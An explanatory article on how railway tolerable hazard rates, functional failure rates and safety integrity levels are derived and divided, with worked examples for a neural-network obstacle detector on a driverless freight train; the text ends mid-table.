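# Tolerable hazard rates and functional failure rates for AI software on programmable electronic hardware

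## What do hazard rates, failure rates and safety integrity levels measure?

Railway safety engineers set numerical limits on how often hazards may occur and safety functions may fail. A tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest hourly rate at which a given hazard may occur with the risk still accepted. A tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR) is the highest hourly rate at which one safety function may fail dangerously, and engineers obtain it by dividing up a THR. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four classes, with SIL 4 the strictest, that each link a range of TFFRs to the measures a developer must take. The part of the method that calculates from component failure rates deals with equipment whose parts wear out or break. Software that developers train on data instead of writing by hand could now perform some of the functions that have these targets, but it is not obvious that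 the targets apply to such software.

### A driverless freight train

A driverless freight train might use cameras at the front to film the track. A neural network, a kind of software that here analyses the images, must report any obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing. When it reports one, a conventional computer applies the brakes. In this example, the railway has set a target of 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour for obstacle detection.

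The cameras, the computer, the network and the link to the brakes together form an E/E/PE system, which is an electrical, electronic or programmable electronic system that performs a safety function. Here, that function is to report an obstacle early enough for the train to stop. The International Electrotechnical Commission's railway standard IEC 62278-1 (IEC, 2025) defines a function by its output in response to an input, and states that an engineer can specify it without naming the physical means. The railway can therefore specify this function and its target before deciding whether a network, a radar or a human lookout will perform it.

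The same standard defines an accident as an unintended event or series of events that results in harm, including damage to property or the environment as well as injury to people. A hazard is a "condition that can lead to an accident". For the freight train, the accident is the collision with the tree, and the hazard is the situation just before it, when the train is running towards the tree and no command to brake has been given. A hazard does not always lead to an accident. If the obstacle is a person, for example, they may step off the track in time.

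A hazard rate means little unless the system boundary is stated, because the boundary determines which event counts as the hazard. *EN 50126-2* (2017), a railway standard from the European electrical standards committee CENELEC, gives an example in which a driver brakes late or not at all. The braking distance is then too long, and the train passes a signal at danger and enters another train's route. That is the hazard for the railway as a whole, but for anyone analysing only the system below the railway level, the hazard is the long braking distance. In the freight train example, the hazard for the whole railway is an unbraked train heading for an obstacle, while the hazard at the boundary of the detection system is an output of "track clear" when something is there.

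The draft text of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the standard for electronic signalling systems, defines risk as the "combination of the frequency of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Two railway lines with the same hazard rate can have very different risks if one carries timber through empty forest and the other carries chlorine through a town.

A failure is the loss of the ability to perform as required. IEC treats a failure as an event and a fault as a state. When a camera cable snaps, the snapping is the failure and the broken cable is the fault. A dangerous failure can lead to the hazard, while other failures leave the system in a safe state, which for a train usually means standing still. The TFFR includes false negatives, where the network misses a real tree, but not false positives, where it reports a shadow as a tree and the train stops unnecessarily, losing the operator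 time and money. Whether a failure is dangerous can depend on how the system responds. A dead camera is a safe failure if the computer detects the missing image and brakes, but a dangerous one if the computer keeps processing the last good image.

### From accepted risk to a safety integrity level

Each target follows from the one before it, in the order tolerable risk, THR, TFFR, SIL. The first step is to decide how much risk from collisions with obstacles is acceptable, using social and legal criteria as well as engineering ones. Analysts then estimate how often the hazard would lead to an accident and how severe the accident would be, and work backwards to the THR, the highest hazard rate that keeps the risk within the limit. Several functions can cause the hazard, since the detection can miss the tree and the brake command can fail to reach the brakes. Engineers therefore divide the THR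 among the functions, and each function's share is its TFFR, such as the 10^-7 per hour for obstacle detection. The band in which the TFFR lies determines the function's SIL, which sets the development measures its designers have to follow.

Neither the European nor the international standard supplies the numbers for a particular railway. CENELEC makes the railway operator mainly responsible for the risk assessment and the supplier responsible for meeting the resulting requirements.

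A hazard rate is how often a hazard occurs, and a tolerable hazard rate (THR) is a limit on that rate. A supplier who writes "TFFR 10^-7 per hour" in a specification has set a limit but has not yet shown how often the equipment will fail.

A SIL is a set of requirements for a function, not a frequency or a measurement of the finished product. IEC 62278-2 (IEC, 2025), the companion volume on safety methods, attaches both quantitative and qualitative measures to the levels. Calling a function SIL 3 therefore specifies which band its target failure rate lies in and how carefully people have to build it. CENELEC allows engineers to allocate SILs only to electronic functions, so a brake shoe has no SIL, however important it is. A less demanding safety-related function, with a TFFR of 10^-5 per hour or higher, falls below the four levels and gets "basic integrity" instead of a SIL.

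### How to read 10^-9 per hour

The formal definition of a failure rate, which IEC also applies to hazard rates, is a limit. Let T be the moment at which the item fails. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = lim (Δt → 0) P(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t) / Δt

The failure rate at time t is the probability that an item still working at t will fail in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. Because the rate is conditional on the item still working, it describes the next hour of a working unit and does not predict how long the unit will last. IEC permits distance or number of operating cycles instead of hours where those units fit the application better.

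If the failure rate λ is constant, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. A year has 8,760 hours, so at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, one unit in continuous operation produces one expected failure in about 114,000 years. No electronic unit lasts nearly that long, so the rate is easier to understand for a fleet of 114,000 continuously running units, which would have about one such failure a year.

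| Rate per hour | Years of continuous operation per expected event (also the fleet size that gives about one event a year) | Chance of at least one event in 30 years of continuous operation of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 11 | 93% |
| 10^-6 | 114 | 23% |
| 10^-7 | 1,140 | 2.6% |
| 10^-8 | 11,400 | 0.26% |
| 10^-9 | 114,000 | 0.026% |

The freight train's target is in the middle row. Trains stand in yards for much of the year, so suppose each one runs 4,000 hours annually. At exactly 10^-7 per hour, a single train would have a dangerous failure of obstacle detection about once every 2,500 years. A fleet of 500 such trains would run two million hours a year and have one about every five years.

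These figures are averages, so the number of events varies from year to year. A fleet with one expected event a year has a 37% chance of having none in a given year, and will have two or more in about one year out of four. The hourly rate of missed obstacles depends on how often trains meet obstacles as well as on the share that the network misses, so a rate of 10^-7 per hour does not mean that the network misses one obstacle in ten million. The same network can have a low hourly rate on a quiet fenced line and a high one on a line with many level crossings.

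### Failed memory cells and wrong lines of code

The rates in the table apply whatever the cause of a failure, but the methods for estimating and controlling failures depend on the cause. The standards divide failures into two kinds.

A random hardware failure comes from the physical degradation or disturbance of a component. For example, a memory cell in the train's computer may wear out and stick at zero. Nobody can predict which cell will fail or when, but the number of such failures across many computers can be quite regular. If an operator runs 1,000 identical circuit boards for a year, or 8.76 million board-hours, and nine fail, the estimated rate is about 10^-6 per hour. That rate is a reasonable guide to next year as long as the boards and their surroundings stay the same. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, likewise states that a single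 occurrence is uncertain but the rate may be predictable, which makes probability calculations possible.

A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Suppose a routine is meant to discard objects lying beside the track, but a programmer wrote "greater than" where "less than" belonged, so on left-hand curves it discards objects lying on the track. Every train running this version of the program will fail on every left-hand curve where an obstacle lies on the track. Replacing the computer does not help, because the technician will load the same program onto the new one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), part of the European Union's rules on railway risk assessment, defines a systematic failure as one that "occurs repeatedly under some particular combination of inputs" or under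 particular environmental or application conditions. The fault can also lie in manufacturing, installation, operation or maintenance. Hardware can therefore fail systematically too, for example when a designer picks a connector that lets in water and it is fitted to every train.

Past failure counts predict failures from the wrong line of code much less well than failures from the worn memory cell. The faulty routine never fails on a straight railway line but might fail every month on a winding one, although the program is the same. Component data contain no entry for the coding error either. A SIL therefore combines a calculated rate, which covers random hardware failures, with prescribed development measures (reviews, tests, and rules for design and documentation), which are meant to keep systematic faults out.

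### Learned models and fixed parameters

The network on the freight train is a learned model, which means its developers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for recognising, say, a fallen tree. They start with a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, often millions, called parameters. They then feed in images that people have labelled "obstacle" or "clear". An algorithm compares each output with its label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. After enough rounds, the network classifies most of the training images correctly and, if the training went well, most new images of a similar kind.

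The parameters are fixed if the developers stop this adjustment before the train enters service and install the same numbers on every train. The network does not learn from anything its cameras film afterwards. It produces exactly the same output whenever it receives exactly the same image, provided the hardware works and carries out the arithmetic in the same way. To change its behaviour, the developers have to train a new version and release it as a software update. Some learned models keep adjusting their parameters in service, which makes every question about rates harder because a model tested in March may compute a different function by June.

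A network with fixed parameters still runs on a computer with memory cells, so it can miss the tree in two ways. A worn cell can corrupt a parameter, which is an ordinary random hardware failure regardless of how the parameter was set. Alternatively, the hardware can work correctly and the network, with its parameters unchanged since training, can still output "clear" for this particular image.

### The standards

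IEC 61508 is the general standard for E/E/PE systems in all industries. IEC (2010) is the second edition of its part on definitions, and IEC (2025) is a committee draft of the third. Railways have their own family of standards, and a supplier who complies with them does not also have to demonstrate compliance with IEC 61508. EN 50126 covers the overall process and the derivation of targets, EN 50129 covers the electronic systems for signalling, and EN 50716, the successor to EN 50128, covers the software. IEC 62278-2:2025 is the international counterpart of EN 50126-2. IEC derived it from the European text and published it with Part 1 to replace a 2002 standard.

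Some of these standards are being revised. The 2017 edition of EN 50126-2 is still current, and CENELEC confirmed it in a review that closed in May 2026. EN 50126-1 has an amendment, A1, which appears in the Moldovan national adoption *SM EN 50126-1:2018/A1:2025* (2025). CENELEC completed the formal vote on a new edition of EN 50129 on 13 March 2026. In May, the standards catalogue gave its publication date as 14 May 2026 but still listed it as unpublished. The new edition is to replace the 2018 edition, and the draft proposed a three-year transition before countries must withdraw conflicting national standards.

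## How is a tolerable hazard rate set?

Under European Union law, the "proposer" must decide how much risk is acceptable before a THR can be set. The proposer is usually the railway company or manufacturer that wants to make a significant change. Under Regulation 402/2013, the EU's common safety method for risk assessment, the proposer can follow an established code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. The proposer may choose any of these routes or combine them, as Jovicic (2017) explains in *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets*, which the EU's railway agency published. The independent body that assesses the work must not impose a route.

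### Codes of practice, reference systems and explicit estimates

A code of practice is a recognised standard or rule that already controls the hazard. If the proposer applies it and it fully covers the hazard, that hazard needs no further work and no calculated rate. The comparison route needs a reference system that the railway already accepts as safe and that performs the same function, with the same interfaces and under similar operating conditions. On the third route, the proposer estimates how often the hazard will occur and how much harm it will do, then compares the result with a criterion. The estimate can be qualitative or quantitative, but a THR normally comes from a quantitative one.

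Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, tried all three routes on main-line trains that run without a driver. They analysed the on-board modules that drive the train, react to incidents and store route data, and left the perception system, which looks for obstacles, to another team. Codes of practice fully covered a few hazards. For example, the specifications of the European Train Control System describe equipment that stops a train from speeding regardless of who or what is driving. But most codes are written for trains with a driver in the cab, and the team found none for driverless trains on a complex railway. The team did not use driverless metros, the obvious reference system, for any hazard because they run in such different conditions. It had to use explicit estimation for most of the hazards.

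The driverless freight train poses much the same problem. A code written for drivers does not specify how reliably a camera system must recognise a fallen tree, and the closest thing to a similar system is a human driver watching the track.

### GAMAB, MEM and ALARP

An explicit estimate is useful only if there is a criterion to compare it against, and European countries have developed several criteria. CENELEC's *Systematic allocation of safety integrity requirements* (2007), a technical report on signalling, leaves the choice among them to national or European law.

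GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable systems already in service. Because only overall safety is compared, one hazard may become more frequent if the railway makes up for it elsewhere. Methods of this type take the THR from the performance of existing systems and, as CENELEC notes, do not calculate the risk explicitly. For instance, if an older system's records showed two hazardous failures in 20 million operating hours, the new system's THR would be 10^-7 per hour. GAMAB therefore depends on good records of a comparable system, and it carries over whatever level of safety that system had.

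MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, uses an absolute limit instead. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group. In industrialised countries this is the rate for older children, about 2 × 10^-4 deaths per person per year. A new technical system may add only a small fixed share of this rate, usually 5%, or 10^-5 deaths per person per year. The share is small because each person uses or lives near many technical systems, and their risks add up.

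Under the British criterion, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit. The risk must also not exceed an upper limit, whatever the cost of meeting it. ALARP does not produce a THR by itself, because the stopping point depends on the price of the remaining measures. A second camera that was too expensive ten years ago might be reasonably practicable today.

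### From deaths per year to hazards per hour

MEM gives a limit in deaths per person per year, while a THR is a number of hazards per hour. A short formula connects them:

individual risk = E × HR × P(accident | hazard) × P(death | accident)

Individual risk is the chance per year that one particular person dies because of this hazard. E is the number of hours a year that person is exposed to it, and HR is the hazard rate per hour. The other two terms are the probability that the hazard leads to an accident and the probability that the accident kills the person.

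To find the THR, an analyst puts the tolerable risk on the left and solves for HR. Here is an example in which all the inputs are invented, although the first equals the usual MEM limit:

1. The tolerable risk is 10^-5 deaths per person-year, and ten hazards share it equally, so each hazard gets 10^-6.
2. The person is exposed for 500 hours a year.
3. One hazard in ten leads to an accident, and one accident in five kills the person, so the chance of death per hazard is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.
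4. The THR is 10^-6 / (500 × 0.02) = 10^-7 per hour for each hazard.

The answer depends heavily on inputs that analysts often have to estimate from thin data. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | THR for each hazard, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10^-7 |
| 50 hours of exposure a year instead of 500 | 10^-6 |
| Twenty hazards share the limit instead of ten | 5 × 10^-8 |
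| One hazard in two leads to an accident instead of one in ten | 2 × 10^-8 |
| Every accident kills the person instead of one in five | 2 × 10^-8 |

The formula also assumes that the hazard is over quickly. Suppose instead that a detector stops working and stays that way for ten hours until somebody tests it, and that the person's 500 hours consist of 500 separate one-hour visits to the track. A visit is now dangerous if the detector fails during that hour or in the ten hours before it. The effective exposure rises from 500 to 5,500 hours, and the THR falls to about 9 × 10^-9 per hour.

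Individual risk does not account for how many people each accident kills. A passenger faces the same individual risk whether accidents kill one person each or kill fifty each but happen a fiftieth as often. Many people consider the rarer, larger accidents worse, and a railway that agrees needs a criterion that takes the number of victims into account.

### The European design targets

Two proposers who chose different inputs could calculate different THRs for the same piece of equipment, and a supplier might then have to repeat the argument in every country. In 2015, the European Commission's Regulation 2015/1136 introduced two ready-made limits, the harmonised design targets or CSM-DT:

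- 10^-9 per operating hour, if a failure of the function could credibly lead directly to an accident that typically affects a large number of people and kills more than one.
- 10^-7 per operating hour, if the accident would typically affect a very small number of people and kill at least one.

Jovicic gives derailment as an example of the first kind of accident and a train door that opens by itself as an example of the second. Most derailments do not kill several people, but one plausibly could. The proposer has to choose the stricter target if the kind of accident it covers is credible, but can ignore far-fetched scenarios. If nobody could plausibly die, neither target applies.

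"Directly" means that no effective barrier outside the system would prevent the accident. Where there is such a barrier, the proposer can allow the function to fail more often. Foreste and colleagues first gave each function a target that matched the worst credible outcome, adding targets of 10^-6 per hour for accidents that only injure people and 10^-5 per hour for possible minor injuries. They then relaxed the target where another technical system, a member of staff or a physical circumstance would reduce the danger. For example, if the brakes fail to hold a train in a station, it will roll away only if the track slopes.

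The targets are optional, and the regulation excludes purely mechanical parts such as axles. A supplier who meets them can expect other member states to recognise the risk assessment. A state may demand a stricter figure only to maintain its existing level of safety, and must do so through a formally notified national rule. According to Jovicic, the two figures reflect the safety levels European railways already achieve and are similar to those in civil aviation. They apply to individual functions, so they do not define an acceptable risk for a whole railway.

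The proposer must demonstrate the 10^-9 or 10^-7 target for random failures only, because the CENELEC standards treat systematic failures as impossible to quantify. For systematic failures, the proposer must show that the developers followed safety and quality processes strict enough for the target, which in practice usually means the measures for the corresponding SIL. The proposer must also record the conditions under which the railway can integrate the system safely, and pass them on to whoever is responsible for integration. Jovicic therefore describes the targets as "semi-quantitative".

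If the errors of the freight train's neural network count as systematic failures, a supplier could demonstrate a rate of 10^-7 per hour without counting any of the trees that the network misses while the hardware is working properly.

### Where the freight train's 10^-7 comes from

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) set a THR of 10^-7 per hour for false negatives from the detection system. They studied freight trains with no staff on board, running at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open railway lines.

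Gleirscher and colleagues took this number from a discussion by Rangra and colleagues in *Risk And Safety Analysis Of Main Line Autonomous Train Operation*, which came out of a French research project with the operator SNCF and the manufacturer Alstom, rather than calculating it with a risk formula. Gleirscher and colleagues justify it by arguing that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They add that a more detailed study by the German project ATO-RISK confirmed this assessment, and that obstacle detection should need at most SIL 3, and possibly a lower level under certain technical and operational conditions. In the final report of a related project, TU Chemnitz expected ATO-RISK to finish only at the end of 2023, so the confirmation probably rests on interim results.

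The reasoning fits the second European design target, which covers accidents that affect very few people. It works well if the obstacle is a tree, a track worker or a car. It is weaker on a line where buses use the level crossings, or where a derailed freight wagon could end up in the path of a passenger train. An accident on such a line could credibly kill several people, so the fact that a train carries freight is only a rough guide to the number at risk. By Jovicic's reading of the rules, the stricter 10^-9 target would apply there unless an outside barrier reduced the danger.

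The link between the target and SIL 3 is also inexact. Gleirscher and colleagues assign 10^-7 per hour to SIL 3, while Jovicic assigns it to SIL 2. In the table that Foreste and colleagues use, SIL 2 begins at exactly 10^-7 and SIL 3 covers the rates from 10^-8 up to just below 10^-7. Because the target lies on the border, two engineers can agree on the number and still disagree about which development measures it requires. ATO-RISK's support for SIL 3 could equally support a limit several times stricter than 10^-7.

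Gleirscher and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the railway standards did not yet cover driverless trains, and predicted that an official THR would be no stricter than theirs. So the 10^-7 figure is a proposal from researchers that others have found reasonable, and it has no legal force.

### As good as a human driver

A later German project, safe.trAIn (2025), set its safety target for a driverless regional train by comparison with a human driver. The target was "overall as good as driver", expressed as a 1% probability of failure on demand. A demand is an encounter with an obstacle, so the system may miss one obstacle in a hundred. The project chose a per-demand measure because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. Its engineers calculate the miss rate as 1 − recall, where recall is the fraction of obstacles present that the system detects, using recorded scenarios in which the correct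 answer is known.

The 1% comes from ATO-RISK and further analysis by the project, and it implies that a human driver fails at roughly one obstacle in a hundred. Drivers' misses are hard to count directly, because a driver cannot report a branch they never saw, and the train may push it aside without damage. In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues asked train drivers in Serbia how much particular obstacles matter and how they react to them, then combined the answers with available statistics to propose criteria for safety requirements. A survey like this can show which obstacles a detector most needs to recognise, but not how often drivers overlook them.

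The driver-based target and the limit of 10^-7 per hour can differ greatly. A system that misses 1% of obstacles has 10^-7 misses per hour only if it meets one obstacle in 100,000 hours, which is 25 years of service at 4,000 hours a year. If a train meets one obstacle every year, the same system has 2.5 × 10^-6 misses per hour, which is 25 times the limit, but it would still be acceptable by the driver-based standard. The difference between the two targets comes from the choice between copying the safety of an existing railway and setting an absolute limit. It cannot come from the number of people at risk, because the regional train carries passengers and the freight train does not.

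A comparison with drivers also has to define what counts as a miss. Suppose a driver notices a tree 200 metres ahead when the train needs 700 metres to stop. The driver has detected the tree, but the train hits it anyway. A detection system that reports the tree at the same distance matches the driver but fails at its function in the freight train example, which is to report an obstacle early enough for the train to stop.

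### The controller as a black box

The risk formula contains no information about the equipment. If a train does not brake for a person on the track, the danger to that person is the same whether a driver, a conventional program or a neural network failed to detect them.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) describes the controller as a box that receives information from sensors and sends commands to actuators, such as brakes. The required SIL depends on what happens if the box behaves wrongly, so an analyst can determine it without looking inside. It therefore stays the same if the box contains a learned model, and only the rules for assessing whether the box achieves its SIL may have to change. By this reasoning, an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it, but a robot that gives patients their medicine certainly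 needs one.

CENELEC likewise has the railway authority define its requirements "independent of the technical realisation". One advantage is that a supplier can't ask for a weaker target because neural networks are hard to verify, since people crossing the line have no reason to accept more risk just because the railway bought a newer kind of detector.

The argument is convincing for any hazard already on the list. But analysts compiled the existing lists for trains with drivers, and a learned model can behave dangerously in ways a driver rarely does. For instance, the network might mistake a patch of light in a tunnel for an obstacle and stop the train. An unnecessary stop usually counts as a safe failure, but if a wagon is on fire, the train ought to leave the tunnel, because firefighters will struggle to reach it inside. On a passenger train, people would have to escape on foot through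 smoke. An older hazard list might well omit this case, because a driver who knows the line would hardly ever brake for a patch of light.

Analysts can find such hazards if they look for them. Foreste and colleagues took each output of each function and asked what would happen if it were missing, incorrect, early, late or present when it should not be. Asking the last of these questions about the detector reveals the needless stop. Because the method starts from individual functions, its users warn that it can overlook hazards that arise from the way the railway operates, and they recommend a second analysis that starts from the operation of the whole system. Ueyuemez, in a doctoral thesis on driverless main-line trains, had no operating experience to draw on and used system-theoretic process analysis to work out what could go wrong, including faults in the obstacle sensors.

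CENELEC's 2007 report includes a step for new hazards that arise from the design, and so does CENELEC's *The Specification and Demonstration of Reliability, Availability, Maintainability and Safety (RAMS)* (2012), an early draft of EN 50126-2. Once the supplier has chosen a neural network, the analysts can examine the system's internal design, add the needless stop to the list of hazards and give it its own tolerable hazard rate.

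Hazards added by the network can also change the other targets. In the invented example, ten hazards shared the tolerable risk. If the network adds two more and the railway still divides the risk equally, the THR for each hazard falls from 10^-7 to about 8.3 × 10^-8 per hour. The change is small, but the rate now depends partly on the technology, which the black-box argument was supposed to rule out. Under the SIL table that Foreste and colleagues use, a function whose target is the whole THR would also move from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

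Removing the driver can also change the probabilities in the formula. A driver who feels an impact can warn the signaller, who can stop other trains before they reach the wreckage. With no one on board to give that warning, the same missed obstacle may be more likely to end in deaths. Foreste and colleagues had to reassess each barrier of this kind separately, because the barriers had been designed for trains with drivers. A driverless train with a conventional radar would need the same reassessment.

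A separate limit on needless stops also makes the network harder to design. Its developers could make it miss fewer obstacles by having it report them on weak evidence, but the train would then stop more often in tunnels. The network has to meet both limits with the same setting, unless the railway treats tunnels differently from the rest of the line.

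## How does a hazard rate become failure rates for single functions?

Once the railway has set a THR, the supplier has to divide it among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), the predecessor of the 2007 technical report on signalling, assigns this step to the supplier because the division depends on the design. The supplier has to repeat it for every new architecture, even though the railway may need to analyse the risk only once. CENELEC withdrew the 2007 report in October 2018, and EN 50126-2 now covers the subject.

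### Fault trees

Engineers often draw the division of a hazard rate among functions as a fault tree. The hazard is at the top, and the branches below lead to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures that can each cause the hazard alone, while an AND gate joins failures that cause it only when they are present together.

On the freight train, a missed obstacle and a lost brake command can each cause the hazard alone, so an OR gate joins them and their rates add. If detection fails dangerously at 10^-7 per hour and the command path at 2 × 10^-8, the hazard occurs at 1.2 × 10^-7 per hour. To divide a THR, the engineer chooses shares that add up to no more than the THR.

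Gabler and Hiremath work through a larger case in *Missing the Mark?*, a paper for the Australian consultancy Acmena. The hazard is that a signalling system fails to detect a train, and the THR for the whole system is 5 × 10^-8 per hour. They count about eight interlockings and object controllers, which prevent conflicting routes and operate the trackside equipment, and 60 axle counters, which register the wheels entering and leaving a stretch of track. They count the power supply and the communication equipment as one unit each, because the other equipment fails safe and communicates through safety protocols. That makes 70 units, so each gets 5 × 10^-8 / 70 = 7.14 × 10^-10 per hour.

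| Equipment | Units | Share for the whole group, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Interlockings and object controllers | 8 | 5.71 × 10^-9 |
| Axle counters | 60 | 4.29 × 10^-8 |
| Power supply | 1 | 7.14 × 10^-10 |
| Communication equipment | 1 | 7.14 × 10^-10 |

Equal division assumes that a dangerous failure of any one unit is enough to cause the hazard. It also assumes that all units are equally hard to make safe, which is unlikely for equipment as different as a power supply and an axle counter. The supplier could instead allow 10^-9 for each interlocking, 6 × 10^-10 for each axle counter and 3 × 10^-9 each for power and communication, since these shares also add up to 5 × 10^-8. Because the THR covers the whole system, each unit's allowance depends on how many units there are. If the railway extended the line and doubled the number of units under the same THR, the allowed rate of dangerous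 failures would halve for every axle counter, including those already installed, even though they would be no more dangerous than before.

The failure rates can be added even if the failures aren't independent. If two failures tend to happen together, the sum counts some hazards twice, so the true hazard rate is lower than the calculated one.

### When two failures must coincide

Suppose the freight train has a radar as well as the camera system, and either can trigger the brakes. The hazard then arises only when both functions have failed, so an AND gate joins them.

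The first function fails λ1 times per hour and stays failed for t1 hours. At a random moment, the chance that it is in a failed state is therefore about λ1 × t1. The second function fails λ2 times per hour, so it fails during one of these periods at a rate of λ2 × λ1 × t1. The failures can also happen in the opposite order, at a rate of λ1 × λ2 × t2. Adding the two gives:

hazard rate ≈ λ1 × λ2 × (t1 + t2)

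Each t consists of what CENELEC calls the fault detection time, from the fault to its discovery, and the negation time, from the discovery until the system is in a safe state. If a technician tests the equipment at fixed intervals, a fault goes undiscovered for half an interval on average.

If two functions each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and each failure takes one hour to detect and make safe, the hazard rate is 10^-5 × 10^-5 × 2 = 2 × 10^-10 per hour. Each function would fail about once in 11 years of continuous operation, but both would be in a failed state at the same time only about once in 570,000 years.

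That result depends on the one hour as much as on the failure rates:

| Time to detect a failure and make it safe, for each function | Hazard rate per hour with two functions at 10^-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.6 × 10^-14 |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 48 hours | 9.6 × 10^-9 |
| 1,000 hours | 2 × 10^-7 |

The 48-hour row is realistic. UNISIG, a group of signalling suppliers, analyses the interface between a train and its European Train Control System equipment in *FFFIS TI* (2023), and gives 48 hours as the detection time for faults that regular functional tests reveal.

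The level crossing example in CENELEC's 2001 report seems to rely on a much longer time. It allows 10^-7 undetected failures per hour for the roadside warnings as a whole, but 7 × 10^-6 each for the light signals and the barriers. The higher rates make sense if the lights and barriers must both fail before road users lose all warning. The formula then allows each failure to last about 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

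The formula is an approximation, valid only while λ × t is much smaller than 1. If nobody tested the two functions during a 30-year service life, the formula would give 5 × 10^-5 hazards per hour. That is impossible, because the two functions cannot fail together more often than either one fails, which is 10^-5 per hour. A short IEC annex on common mistakes in quantification includes the use of formulas outside their valid range.

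### What independence requires

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the failure of one function does not make the other's failure more likely. Even a weak connection can make the calculated rate far too low. Suppose that one in every hundred camera system failures has a cause that also disables the radar, such as a fault in a shared power supply. These failures occur at 1% of 10^-5, or 10^-7 per hour. That is 500 times the calculated 2 × 10^-10, and it uses up the freight train's entire target.

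CENELEC defines two items as physically independent if they have no random common cause failures. For the camera and the radar, this means separate power supplies and cables, and enough distance between the two computers that a leaking roof cannot soak both.

Functional independence is stricter, because the items must also have no systematic common cause failures. Two separate computers running the same program can be physically independent but not functionally independent. If the program contains the faulty line that discards obstacles on left-hand curves, both computers will miss the same tree, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the fault. The t in the formula then has no useful value, because the fault has been there since installation and could stay for years. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs may share errors in a similar way.

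CENELEC also discusses process independence, which concerns how people develop the items. Two programs with no code in common can still fail together if both teams worked from the same mistaken specification, or if one person checked both programs and missed the same error in each. Using separate teams reduces this risk, but both teams still need a description of what counts as an obstacle, and a mistake in a shared description can affect both programs.

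CENELEC requires functional independence when the supplier divides a THR among functions. Physical independence is enough when the supplier then divides a function's rate among the pieces of equipment that perform it. *A Safety Allocation Methodology for a New Train Development* (Cozzarin, Guesdon and Roland, 2016) describes how the manufacturer Alstom handles these requirements. Alstom's engineers assume independence while they draw up the requirements, then look for hardware and software failures that could disable several subsystems at once. If they cannot rule these out, every subsystem involved has to meet the SIL of the overall function.

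### The SIL table

With the THR divided among the functions, the engineer looks up the SIL for each TFFR. CENELEC sets these bands in EN 50126-2:

| TFFR per hour | Level |
|---|---|
| From 10^-9 to below 10^-8 | SIL 4 |
| From 10^-8 to below 10^-7 | SIL 3 |
| From 10^-7 to below 10^-6 | SIL 2 |
| From 10^-6 to below 10^-5 | SIL 1 |
| 10^-5 or higher | Basic integrity |

This puts the freight train's borderline target of 10^-7 in SIL 2. Copies of this table are worth checking against the standard, because some secondary sources shift it by a factor of ten. Railway News' *EN 50126 RAMS Standard*, for example, gives SIL 4 as a rate below 10^-9 per hour. Shifting the other bands to match would put the freight train's obstacle detection in SIL 1 and lead to weaker development measures than the standard requires.

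Engineers use the table only for functions. They divide each function's rate further among computers, sensors and cables, but CENELEC gives all of these the function's SIL, and the software normally gets the same SIL too.

Suppose a function has a TFFR of 10^-9 per hour, which means SIL 4. The supplier builds it from two computers that each fail at 10^-5 per hour, with one hour to detect a failure and make it safe. The calculated rate is 2 × 10^-10 per hour, a fifth of the limit. If the supplier ignored the rule and looked up 10^-5 in the table for each computer, both would be assigned basic integrity, and a SIL 4 function would run on software written with few of the prescribed precautions. The second computer protects the train if a memory cell wears out in the first, but it gives no protection against a coding error that is in both.

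Faster fault detection makes the abuse worse. With a detection time of one second, each computer could fail about once a month and the pair's calculated failure rate would still meet 10^-9 per hour. Cozzarin and colleagues point out that a short detection time improves only the figure for random failures, so it should not lower the SIL. They derive the SIL from how much a function has to reduce the risk, regardless of detection time. Their method does not allow a claim of 10^-9 per hour for two redundant functions at SIL 0, an older name for the class below SIL 1.

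Some engineers believe that safety integrity levels (SILs) can be added together. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, reports being told that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508. But of the standards he compared, only a British defence standard allowed such combinations. Under that standard, two independent SIL 3 components could form a SIL 4 function if the part that combined their outputs was also SIL 4.

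Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, reasonably objects to keeping the SIL unchanged when a supplier installs two differently designed shutdown systems. Under IEC 61508, the software in both must still meet the full SIL, so the supplier gets no credit for the difference. Bishop would limit the dangerous faults the two systems share and relax the limits for each one. This would reward useful diversity, but the supplier would have to show how many faults the designs share, which is hard to know before they fail.

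The rule also doesn't define what counts as one function, so engineers have to decide that before they look up a SIL. In Gabler and Hiremath's example, the 60 axle counters together have a tolerable failure rate of 4.29 × 10^-8 per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. For a single axle counter in the same equipment, the rate is 7.14 × 10^-10 per hour, which is stricter than any band in the table.

### Failures per demand

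The railway table uses hourly rates. IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions that are rarely needed, such as a cut-out that switches off a motor when it overheats. This scale uses the probability of failure on demand, because the cut-out only has to work when the motor gets too hot. As Redmill describes the standard, this scale applies if there is no more than one demand a year, and the hourly scale applies to everything else.

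| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
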